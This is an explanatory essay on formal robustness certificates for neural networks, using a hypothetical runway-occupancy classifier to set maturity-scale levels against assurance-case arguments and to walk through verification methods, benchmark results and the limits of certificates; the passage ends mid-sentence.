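# Formal robustness certificates as evidence in maturity scores and assurance arguments

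## Two ways to count a proof about a neural network

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network's output stays the same for every input within stated limits of a given one. Some certificates hold only with high probability. Computer scientists developed them after finding that a trained network can change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. An engineer who builds a network into an aircraft or a car can use a certificate to qualify the network for a level on a maturity scale, which grades how rigorously a team built and checked a model. The engineer can also use it as evidence in an assurance argument, a structured case that links a claim about a system to evidence through stated reasons and assumptions.

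In a hypothetical landing aid for small aircraft, a camera views the runway ahead and a neural network labels each image "clear" or "occupied". The developers test the network on 1,000 labelled images that they did not use in training, and it labels 950 correctly. They then use a verifier, a program that tries to prove a given property of a network or find a counterexample, to check whether changing each pixel by at most ε = 2/255 can change an image's label. For 700 images, the label is correct and the verifier proves that it cannot change. The network's accuracy is therefore 95%, and its certified accuracy, the share of test images both correctly labelled and certified at that ε, is 70%.

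Cameras commonly store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 2/255 means two steps on that scale. A pixel at 120 may change to anything between 118 and 122, a difference too small for anyone looking at the picture to see.

The component is hypothetical, but it resembles real systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes a camera-based landing guidance system among the worked cases in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents image datasets for autonomous landing, describes work by Kouvaros and colleagues, who applied formal verification to networks that pick out key points in an image so that software can estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The hazard is real as well. The US aviation regulator reported that severe runway incursions rose 44% in 2025, although the total number of incursions fell slightly (Ryan,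 2026, *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*).

### Why two steps of brightness can flip a label

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of certification methods, describes a neural network classifier as a function built in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). The last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the output. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels most example images correctly, so an engineer who inspects the finished network will find no line of code that defines an aircraft on a runway.

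An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a network mislabels, although it labels the original correctly. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard-camera picture in which turning one pixel green changes the network's output from a red traffic light to a green one. They concede that this case is arguably artificial, but also show a real road sign on which someone had modified the digit 3.

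Much of the explanation is plain addition. Consider a classifier with a single layer and a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The margin by which "occupied" beats "clear" is then a weighted sum of 10,000 brightness values:

m(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀ + b

Suppose every weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and the margin for one image is 3. An attacker darkens each positive-weight pixel by 2/255 and brightens each negative-weight pixel by the same amount (ignoring pixels that are already fully black or white). Each change lowers the margin by only about 0.0004, but all 10,000 together lower it by 10,000 × 0.05 × 2/255 ≈ 3.9. The margin falls from 3 to about −0.9, and the label flips to "clear".

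Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel independently moves up or down by 2/255 with equal probability, the effects mostly cancel, and the margin typically shifts by 0.05 × 2/255 × √10,000 ≈ 0.04. A team could test this image with random noise for years and never see the label change. Real networks have many layers and more complicated arithmetic, but small coordinated changes can build up in them in much the same way. A proof is useful because it covers the worst combination of changes as well as the likely ones. It establishes local robustness, a property that holds for one input and one region around it.

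The invented figures for the runway classifier are a little optimistic. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained networks specifically so that a verifier could certify them. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, their network reached 79.21% accuracy and 65.08% certified accuracy at the same ε of 2/255. Both of the runway classifier's figures are higher, though it has only two labels to choose from.

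In the same experiments, Melis and colleagues' certifiable network, the "student", learned partly from a "teacher" network of the same design, which they had trained to resist attacks without regard to certification. The teacher was more accurate, at 88.67%, and kept the right label on 72.41% of images under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, against 68.39% for the student. Yet the teacher's certified accuracy was roughly zero, because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The student therefore ranks far ahead if we count proofs, but behind if we count correct answers or failed attacks. Its proofs do provide something the teacher lacks, since a failed attack doesn't show that a stronger one would also fail. Still, a missing certificate is weak evidence that an answer is fragile. Of the 250 runway images that the network labels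 correctly without a certificate, some may have an adversarial example nearby, and for others the verifier may have run out of time.

### The 700 as a level

Suppose the company that makes the landing aid grades all its models on a five-level scale, also invented, on which level 4 requires "robustness formally verified". An assessor asks for the verifier's report, checks that it is for the right network, notes the ε and the count, and records level 4.

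Such an entry lets a manager with forty models see which have been formally analysed and which have had only ordinary testing, without reading a single verifier report. But it leaves out detail. Unless the scale sets a minimum, a network with 300 certified images, or one certified at half the ε, could earn the same level as this network.

The wording of the entry can also mislead. EASA's glossary defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under all foreseeable conditions". It has a separate term, stability of the model, for the narrower property that small input changes produce only small output changes, which is much closer to what the 700 proofs show. An aviation specialist who reads "robustness formally verified" could reasonably take it to cover fog, glare and unfamiliar airfields, none of which the verifier checked.

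### The 700 as evidence

The safety engineer on the same project has to persuade a certifying authority that the aircraft will not land on an occupied runway, and she wants to use the 700 proofs as evidence.

Her document is an assurance case, or a safety case when safety is its subject. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the argument inside such a case as "a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim". The lowest claims rest on evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws this as a diagram in which goals hold the claims, strategies explain how lower goals support higher ones, solutions point to evidence, and other boxes hold context, assumptions and justifications. The other common notation, from Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, has three main elements. A claim is a statement that can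 be true or false, an argument describes how the claim is supported, and evidence is a reference to something like a test report.

In either notation, a first sketch of her case might run like this, from the top down:

1. The aircraft will not land on an occupied runway.
2. When the runway is occupied, the classifier labels the image "occupied".
3. Small disturbances of the image do not turn "occupied" into "clear".
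4. Evidence: the verifier's report, with 700 of 1,000 test images both right and certified at ε = 2/255.

Each line has to give a reason to believe the line above it, and the first problem is in the lowest step. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 images show an occupied runway. The 700 certificates might cover 250 of those images and 450 images of clear runways, or 450 occupied and 250 clear. The share of occupied images with a certificate would be 50% or 90%, but the assessor would record level 4 either way. Line 3 depends on the certificates for occupied runways, because a false "clear" can put two aircraft in the same place, while a false "occupied" would more likely cause a needless go-around.

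The steps further up the argument are larger. Line 2 concerns every occupied runway the camera will ever see, and line 1 also depends on what the pilot or autopilot does with the label. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) accept that verification can support low-level claims, such as the local robustness of a network on a given input. But they call such methods "insufficient by themselves" to justify claims about the safety of a whole system, and their framework combines verification with other evidence.

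The engineer could draw the four lines above as a well-formed diagram without closing these gaps. The SCSC standard states that GSN documents an argument somebody asserts and does not make it true. ISO/IEC 15026, the international standard for assurance cases, requires a case to contain a top-level claim, argumentation, evidence and explicit assumptions, but sets no requirements for their quality. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), which proposes a stricter way to track evidence, notes that notations such as GSN leave the logic of the claims and the scope of the evidence to the analyst.

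### Meeting the specification and choosing it

The engineering distinction between verification and validation describes part of the difficulty. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification, or the product built to it, is the right one. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Barry Boehm (1984) with the best-known wording, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* makes the same distinction for finished products. Verification compares the product with its approved requirements, while validation tests it under realistic or simulated conditions to see whether it suits its mission and typical users.

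Requirements also need validation. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) distinguish between whether requirements are well written and whether they properly represent what the customer needs. A requirement can be precise, consistent and easy to check but still misrepresent those needs.

Formal verification, as the name suggests, falls on the first side of the line. It tries to prove that a system satisfies a given specification. For the runway classifier, the specification is roughly that the label for a given image stays correct under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. The verifier settles this for 700 images. It cannot determine whether 2/255 was a sensible figure, or whether pixel-by-pixel changes resemble anything that happens to a camera on final approach. Low sun or a wet lens can shift large parts of an image by dozens of brightness steps. Melis and colleagues chose their values of ε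 to match earlier papers, which makes results comparable. That is a good reason in a laboratory, but a safety engineer needs a reason based on conditions at airfields.

In some other kinds of software, the specification is closer to the need. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) start from requirements in structured English, use templates to turn them into formal assertions, check those assertions with proof tools and automatically feed the results into an assurance case. A requirement such as "the arm stops when the guard opens" (an invented example) translates fairly directly, because the guard and the arm are already named items in a model of the software. "Occupied" doesn't, because nobody can specify, in terms of 10,000 brightness values, exactly which images show an occupied runway. If someone could, there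 would be little need to train a network. So the developers prove a property they can specify, that the label stays the same near particular images, and the engineer has to explain how that property relates to her original requirement.

In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, a summary of their method for building assurance cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make this explanation a separate step that needs its own justification. The step leads from a "measured claim", which sits directly above each item of evidence and states what the evidence is, to a "useful claim" above it, which states what the evidence means. For the landing aid, the measured claim is that 700 of 1,000 test images are both classified correctly and certified at ε = 2/255. The useful claim could be line 3 of the engineer's sketch, that small disturbances do not turn "occupied" into "clear".

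The assessor can record the measured claim and stop there. Suppose the developers took all 1,000 images in daylight, but the landing aid will also fly at night. The verifier's report is still correct, and level 4 stands unless the scale sets requirements for test data. The engineer, however, must either find a reason why daylight proofs bear on night landings or narrow her claim to daylight. An argument needs a reason why the result bears on a claim, in addition to the summary of a team's work that a level gives. The open questions are which further premises would supply that reason for the 700 proofs, and whether the level that records the proofs could ever substitute for it.

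## What a robustness certificate says and how it is computed

Each of the 700 proofs concerns a single image. Take one, x₀, that shows an occupied runway. The verifier has established that

for every image x: if no pixel of x differs from the same pixel of x₀ by more than 2/255, then the network labels x "occupied".

This is local robustness as Kwiatkowska and Zhang define it, a statement about every point in a neighbourhood of one labelled input. If the camera records brightness in whole steps, each of the 10,000 pixels can take five values, from two steps down to two steps up. That gives 5^10,000 possible images, a number with 6,990 digits. Nobody can run the network on all of them, and testing a million would leave almost all of them unchecked.

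An engineer has to fix four things before such a statement means anything: the network, the input, the perturbation set and the output condition.

A certificate applies to a network with one particular set of weights. If the developers retrain the network with pictures from new airfields, the 700 proofs no longer apply, even if accuracy goes up. Whether the aircraft's computer calculates exactly what the verifier analysed is a separate problem. A certificate for one video frame also does not extend to the next frame unless every pixel of the next frame is within two steps of the corresponding pixel in the first.

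The perturbation set is the set of disturbed inputs that the certificate covers, and it can allow different changes at different pixels. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of problems in which a camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The researchers who built the problems worked out how dark and how bright each pixel could become during the movement, and gave the verifiers those ranges.

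The output condition specifies what has to stay the same. For Kwiatkowska and Zhang, it is the label. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) instead requires that the network's output scores move by no more than a small amount δ. A network can meet either condition and fail the other. A tiny change in the scores can flip the label if "occupied" leads "clear" by 5.1 to 5.0, but the scores can move a long way without changing the label if the lead is 15 to 5.

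### Why certificates are local

Global robustness drops the fixed input and requires any two possible images within ε of each other to get the same label.

No useful classifier has this property. A photograph that the network labels "clear" can be turned into one that it labels "occupied" by moving every pixel towards its value in the second photograph, at most two brightness steps at a time. This takes at most 128 moves. The label must change during at least one of them, although no pixel shifts by more than two steps in that move. The argument works for any network that uses both labels.

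Researchers therefore weaken the requirement. Cordeiro and colleagues mention confidence-based robustness, which covers all inputs but allows the label to change close to the decision boundary, where the network's confidence is low. Such properties compare two runs of the same network, and the standard file format for verification problems could not express them without special tooling. A new version, released in 2026, can describe several runs of one network. Nearly all published certificates for image classifiers are still local, and "certificate" below means a local one.

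Certificates are also either deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic certificate is a mathematical proof, while a probabilistic one is based on random sampling and has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

### Interval bounds, by hand

An image's margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The network is locally robust at x₀ exactly when the smallest margin in the perturbation set is above zero, so a verifier can reason about this one number instead of every image. Finding the minimum is hard, but the verifier only needs to prove a lower bound on it that is above zero.

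The cheapest way to get such a number is interval bound propagation, which pushes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. A very small network is enough to show both how it works and how it fails:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Let a positive y mean "occupied". The input is (1.0, 0.2), where y = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and ε is 0.1. The calculation runs as follows:

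1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. x₁ + x₂ therefore lies between 1.0 and 1.4, and x₁ − x₂ between 0.6 and 1.0.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing: h₁ lies in [1.0, 1.4] and h₂ in [0.6, 1.0].
4. The lowest possible y is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0.0, and the highest is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8.

The lower bound is 0.0, so the method fails to prove that y is positive, even though it is. Neither ReLU changes its input, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.6.

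The slack comes from step 4. For y to reach 0.0, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 1.0, but the first requires x₁ = 0.9 and the second requires x₁ = 1.1. Interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each neuron and discards their shared dependence on x₁. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the ranges keep widening.

The computed range may be too wide but never too narrow, so any property the method proves is true. Verification researchers call this soundness. The method is incomplete, however, because it leaves some true properties unproved.

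### Linear bounds and splitting into cases

Linear relaxation avoids this particular failure by passing formulas, instead of ranges, through the network. It records h₁ as x₁ + x₂ and h₂ as x₁ − x₂. When it subtracts them, x₁ cancels, which gives the exact range from 0.2 to 0.6.

Things get harder when a neuron's input can fall on either side of zero. Move the same network to the input (0.4, 0.3) and raise ε to 0.25. Now x₁ lies in [0.15, 0.65] and x₂ in [0.05, 0.55], so z = x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −0.4 to 0.6. ReLU is flat over part of that range and sloping over the rest, and no single straight line matches it. Linear relaxation puts a line above the bend, from 0 at z = −0.4 to 0.6 at z = 0.6:

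ReLU(z) ≤ 0.6z + 0.24

Since y subtracts h₂, an upper bound on h₂ gives a lower bound on y:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.6(x₁ − x₂) − 0.24 = 0.4x₁ + 1.6x₂ − 0.24

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.15 and x₂ = 0.05, where it equals −0.10. The line gives a tighter bound than plain intervals, which would have given −0.40, but the proof still fails because the bound is negative.

A calculation that needs a lower bound on ReLU can use any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, since no such line rises above the function. The verifier α-CROWN adjusts the slope for each neuron to make the final bound as tight as it can.

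Branch and bound deals with the bend by considering its two sides separately:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.2.

Every input falls under one of the two cases, and y is positive in both, so the property holds. The verifier follows the same procedure for a real network. It computes linear bounds, and if they are too loose, it picks a neuron with an undecided sign, splits the problem in two and computes the bounds again for each half. Once it has fixed the sign of every neuron, the network is linear within each case and nothing needs approximating. The method is therefore complete, meaning that given unlimited time it either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

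The difficulty is the time this takes, because each undecided neuron can double the number of cases to check. Thirty undecided neurons may produce about a billion cases, and image networks can have thousands of such neurons. Good bounds usually eliminate most cases early, but this is not guaranteed.

Mixed-integer programming hands the same choices to a general-purpose optimiser. For h₂ above, an engineer adds a variable d that must be either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

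h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z, h₂ ≤ 0.6d, h₂ ≤ z + 0.4(1 − d)

Setting d = 0 forces h₂ to 0, and setting d = 1 forces h₂ to z, which matches ReLU exactly. The optimiser then looks for the smallest y. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses this encoding only for smaller networks.

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solving treats each neuron's sign as a true-or-false proposition. The solver guesses some signs and uses linear arithmetic to check whether any input could produce them. If none could, it records the conflict as a new rule, which can eliminate many other combinations before it tries them. The tool NeuralSAT works this way.

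All three methods can take exponentially long in bad cases, and Edoardo Manino's contribution to the 2026 competition illustrates why. He generates random logic formulas of a type called 3-SAT and turns each into a ReLU network with one hidden layer that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such formula quickly. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves all its instances in polynomial time.

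### Randomized smoothing

The methods so far require access to every weight in the network, but randomized smoothing only requires running the network, because it certifies a different classifier built on top of it.

Call the original network f. The smoothed classifier g gives an image the label that f would return most often if someone added random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Nobody can calculate g exactly, so the certificate has to come from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) applies the procedure to the CIFAR-10 photographs with σ = 0.25 and these steps:

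1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 10,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate comes up.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability of the candidate, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is below 0.5, abstain. Otherwise, certify that g keeps the candidate label for every image within a distance R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

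The fresh copies in step 2 matter, because a label that won the first draw may have won partly by luck.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. To reach that p, the candidate has to be the output in about 9,930 of the 10,000 runs.

The formula comes from a worst case. Suppose f returns the candidate on 99% of the noisy copies. An attacker who moves the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. The attacker does best if all the images with other labels lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the move. For the region beyond the boundary to hold 1% of the cloud, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the centre. The candidate therefore keeps its majority until the attacker has moved the image by 2.33σ, when its share drops to one half. If the other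 labels were arranged in any other way, the attacker would have to move the image further.

The radius of 0.58 can't be compared directly with 2/255 (about 0.008) because the two numbers use different measures of distance. Smoothing uses straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes (written ℓ₂). The proofs for the runway classifier limit the largest change to any one pixel (written ℓ∞). On a 10,000-pixel image, an ℓ₂ radius of 0.58 permits a change of 148 brightness steps if only one pixel changes, but only about 1.5 steps per pixel if all of them change equally. The radius therefore doesn't cover the runway classifier's perturbation set, in which every pixel may change by two steps at once.

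The certificate also applies to g, not f, so it doesn't cover the installed system if the developers put f alone in the aircraft. To use the certificate, they have to run f on many noisy copies of each frame and take the most common output. With 10,000 copies per frame and ten frames a second, that is 100,000 runs a second.

The certificate holds only with the stated confidence. At 99.9%, the sampling in step 3 may overstate p for one image in a thousand, so a run over 1,000 test images could issue one false certificate on average. More samples can lower this risk but not remove it. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, p is only about 0.9993, so R cannot exceed 0.80.

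### Lipschitz bounds

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than L × r. If the margin at an image is m and the margin function has constant L, the label cannot change within a distance of m/L. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and one division.

The single-layer classifier introduced earlier has 10,000 weights of size 0.05 and a margin of 3. When the limit is on the largest change to any pixel, L is the sum of the sizes of the weights, which is 500. The label therefore cannot change if every pixel changes by less than 3/500 = 0.006, or about 1.5 brightness steps. This agrees with the earlier finding that two steps were enough to flip the label.

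For a deep network, an engineer can multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants to get an upper bound on L, but the product is usually much too large, which makes the certified radius almost zero. Researchers therefore design networks in which no layer can stretch distances, so that the product is at most 1, but this restricts what the network can learn. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), Lipschitz bounds and smoothing are both most effective for ℓ₂ distances. There are exceptions, such as SortNet, a specialised design for per-pixel limits.

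### Proved, refuted or out of time

A verifier run can end in three ways. It may prove the property. It may find a counterexample, an input inside the perturbation set that breaks the output condition, which anyone can check by running the network on it. Or it may stop without an answer, because time ran out or because an incomplete method could neither prove nor disprove the property, as happened with interval arithmetic at (1.0, 0.2).

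Certified accuracy counts only proofs, so it puts refuted images and undecided ones together. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training Lipschitz networks, states the relation between the three quantities involved:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Here the true robust accuracy is the share of test images that are both correctly labelled and locally robust. The share that are correctly labelled and proved robust is a lower bound on it, and the share that are correctly labelled and on which attacks fail is an upper bound.

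The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be very large, as it was for the attack-resistant "teacher" of Melis and colleagues. A similar network of De Palma's scored 73.26% under attack at ε = 2/255, but his verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images, so an engineer can learn almost nothing from the two figures about the network's true robustness. He trained a second network with certification in mind, and its figures were 70.71% and 64.4%, which pin down the true value to within a few points.

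Timeouts can determine which network appears more robust. Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks, one a wider version of the other, at ε = 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The narrower network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and the verifier timed out on 6.58% of the images. The wider one has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with timeouts on 14.33%. If all the undecided images are in fact robust, the wider network is the more robust of the two, at 74.61% compared with 72.62%.

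A report on the runway classifier should therefore give the three outcomes separately. Suppose that, of the 250 images with a correct label but no certificate, the verifier found counterexamples for 90 and timed out on the other 160. The true robust accuracy would then lie between 70% and 86%. The developers can also examine the 90 counterexamples.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The best evidence on how verifiers scale comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often around 100 seconds. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150.

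The main track of the 2026 edition had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

The 94% needs some unpacking, as α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the sets show:

| Problem set | Task of the network | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counter-examples | Unsolved |
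|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | Sorting sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
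| Traffic signs | Recognising road signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Certified training | Classifying photographs | Not stated | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision transformers | Classifying photographs, 10 classes | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Almost a third of the problems come from safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. Without that set, the winner's share falls to 91%. The designers of several image sets also removed problems that a simple method could already solve, which lowers the share. The 94% depends on this mix of problems, so an engineer shouldn't read it as the chance that a verifier will settle a question about her own network.

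The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved every property the organisers posed for it, but there were only 18, and some allowed a change to just one pixel. On vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller, it left 77 of 200 problems unsolved at ε = 1/255. Transformers use multiplications and other operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the designers of this set had already reduced the number of layers to make verification easier. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, but the designers caution that the set may not expose false proofs because they had filtered out most of the problems with counterexamples. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which round their weights to +1 or −1.

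Verification tools have improved considerably on the older problems. The ACAS Xu problems date from the first work on verifying such networks, when checking a single property could take days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of under two minutes per problem.

The competition results also show roughly how much case-splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a minimal baseline that searches for counterexamples with a standard attack, then tries linear bounds once, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs, 27% of the winner's total. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the winner had one, so hardware probably explains part of the gap. Even so, attacks seem to find most of the fragile cases with little computation, while most of the proofs take much more.

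### Certified accuracy on standard image sets

For an engineer, the more telling question is how many images a team can certify on a network that it has trained for the purpose. The table shows the highest certified accuracies that Ladner and colleagues, De Palma, and Melis and colleagues report in their 2026 papers, for networks under a per-pixel limit ε:

| Images | ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
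|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues, for SortNet |
| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | Ladner and colleagues |
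| ImageNet64 (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% | De Palma |

Handwritten digits are close to a solved problem. An ε of 0.3 is 76 brightness steps, but the digits stay legible under a change that large because their strokes are nearly white on a nearly black background. Photographs are much harder. On ImageNet64, a set of pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the network certifies one image in seven against a change of one brightness step.

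Certified networks lose more ordinary accuracy as ε grows. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best certified network reaches 83.54%, against 88.23% for De Palma's attack-resistant network. At 8/255 the gap is far larger, with SortNet at 54.84% and De Palma's network at 78.16%. A safety engineer might reasonably reject the certified network at 8/255, since a network that is wrong on nearly half of its undisturbed inputs is of little use in a cockpit, even if its answers are stable.

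Much of the loss comes from how these networks are trained. Certifiable networks are usually trained with the bounds in the objective, which pushes the weights towards values for which the bounds are tight. Surprisingly, crude interval bounds work better for this than more precise ones. Melis and colleagues report one explanation, that tighter bounds make the training objective change more abruptly and so make it harder to optimise. The developers choose how much weight to give the bounds, and each choice produces a different pair of ordinary and certified accuracies. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) object to the custom of publishing only one such pair. They searched systematically for the best available trade-offs, found that many earlier methods had been poorly tuned, and concluded that recent progress is smaller than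 the papers suggest, especially at larger ε. Each row of the table shows only one possible trade-off, and a team that cared more about ordinary accuracy could have chosen another.

More training data raises certified accuracy, but with diminishing returns. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of ten years of work on Lipschitz networks, cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Image generators can supply the extra images, but at that rate a 20% gain requires a training set sixteen times as large.

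The largest current certified networks are also Lipschitz networks. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales them to a billion parameters and improves on earlier certified accuracies on ImageNet by 8% at an ℓ₂ radius of 1 and by 3% at 36/255. These radii are small for ImageNet pictures. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, so a radius of 1 allows each value to change by about two-thirds of one brightness step if all of them change equally.

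## Stable answers and correct answers

A runway classifier that ignores the camera and always answers "clear" is globally robust. No change to an image can change its answer, so every image has a certificate at every ε. But the classifier is useless because it would never warn of anything.

Certified accuracy only partly exposes the problem. If 500 of the 1,000 test images show an occupied runway, the program scores 50%, below the real network's 70%. But if only 10 of the 1,000 show one, the program scores 99% for any value of ε.

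### Certificates on wrong answers

A robustness certificate shows that a network's answer is stable around an input, not that the answer is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood of that image. To certify correctness, the verifier would need the true label, which nobody has when the network is in use.

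Certificates on wrong answers are common. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report how many ImageNet photographs a smoothed classifier certified, and on how many of those it was also right. The last column follows from the other two:

| ℓ₂ radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Share of certificates on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
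| 0.25 | 78.96% | 55.23% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 68.44% | 51.60% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 59.77% | 48.19% | 19% |

Nobody had attacked these photographs. The classifier was simply wrong about many of them, and stably so.

The last column falls as the radius grows, so a large certificate is some evidence that an answer is right. The smoothing radius is in effect a confidence score, and confident answers tend to be right more often. Even at the largest radius, though, one certificate in five belongs to a wrong answer.

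The runway network mislabels 50 of its 1,000 test images. Suppose the verifier can certify 20 of those wrong labels. These 20 don't count towards the 700, but the developers should still look at them. If one shows an occupied runway that the network labels "clear", its certificate is bad news, because no small change to the image will correct the mistake.

### Certificates on manipulated images

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that researchers habitually misdescribe certificates. A certificate bounds the distance from the image being certified to the nearest image that the model labels differently. Researchers usually describe this as a safe distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the certified image is genuine and correctly labelled. If it is, its differently labelled neighbour may be an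 adversarial example, but if an attacker has already altered the certified image, that neighbour may be one with the correct label.

Their Theorem 1 draws the consequence. A certificate of size ε may belong to a correct label or to an incorrect one, so its existence doesn't by itself reveal whether anyone has attacked the input. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of local robustness, but the single-layer classifier described earlier shows that it has some bite. At a margin of 3, its label "occupied" has a certificate for changes of up to about 1.5 brightness steps. Now an attacker shifts every pixel by four steps in the most damaging direction:

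- The margin falls by 10,000 × 0.05 × 4/255 ≈ 7.84, from 3 to −4.84, so the label becomes "clear".
- The certified distance around the altered image is 4.84/500 ≈ 0.0097, or about 2.5 steps.

An attack can give a wrong answer a larger certificate than the right answer had. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can obtain large certificates for wrong answers on ImageNet classifiers, in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*.

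Cullen and colleagues also argue that words such as "certified" and "guarantee" lead users to expect protection in all circumstances, and that a company with this belief may see no need for other security measures. They call the likely result "security theater". They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and reply that false confidence could draw attention away from stronger measures and from further work on the model.

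This is a prediction, and they offer no survey or incident to support it. Their closest support is an analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical method of protecting personal data, where researchers have begun to study how users' expectations affect their behaviour. The prediction is still plausible, because someone could easily misread "robustness formally verified" on a maturity scale.

But they go too far in suggesting that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a certification method currently offers a user. A missing certificate may mean only that the verifier ran out of time. Their theorem also concerns a certificate on its own, whereas the developers of the landing aid know the true label of every test image as well.

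### What a known label adds

With a labelled image x₀, an engineer can argue for correctness as well as stability:

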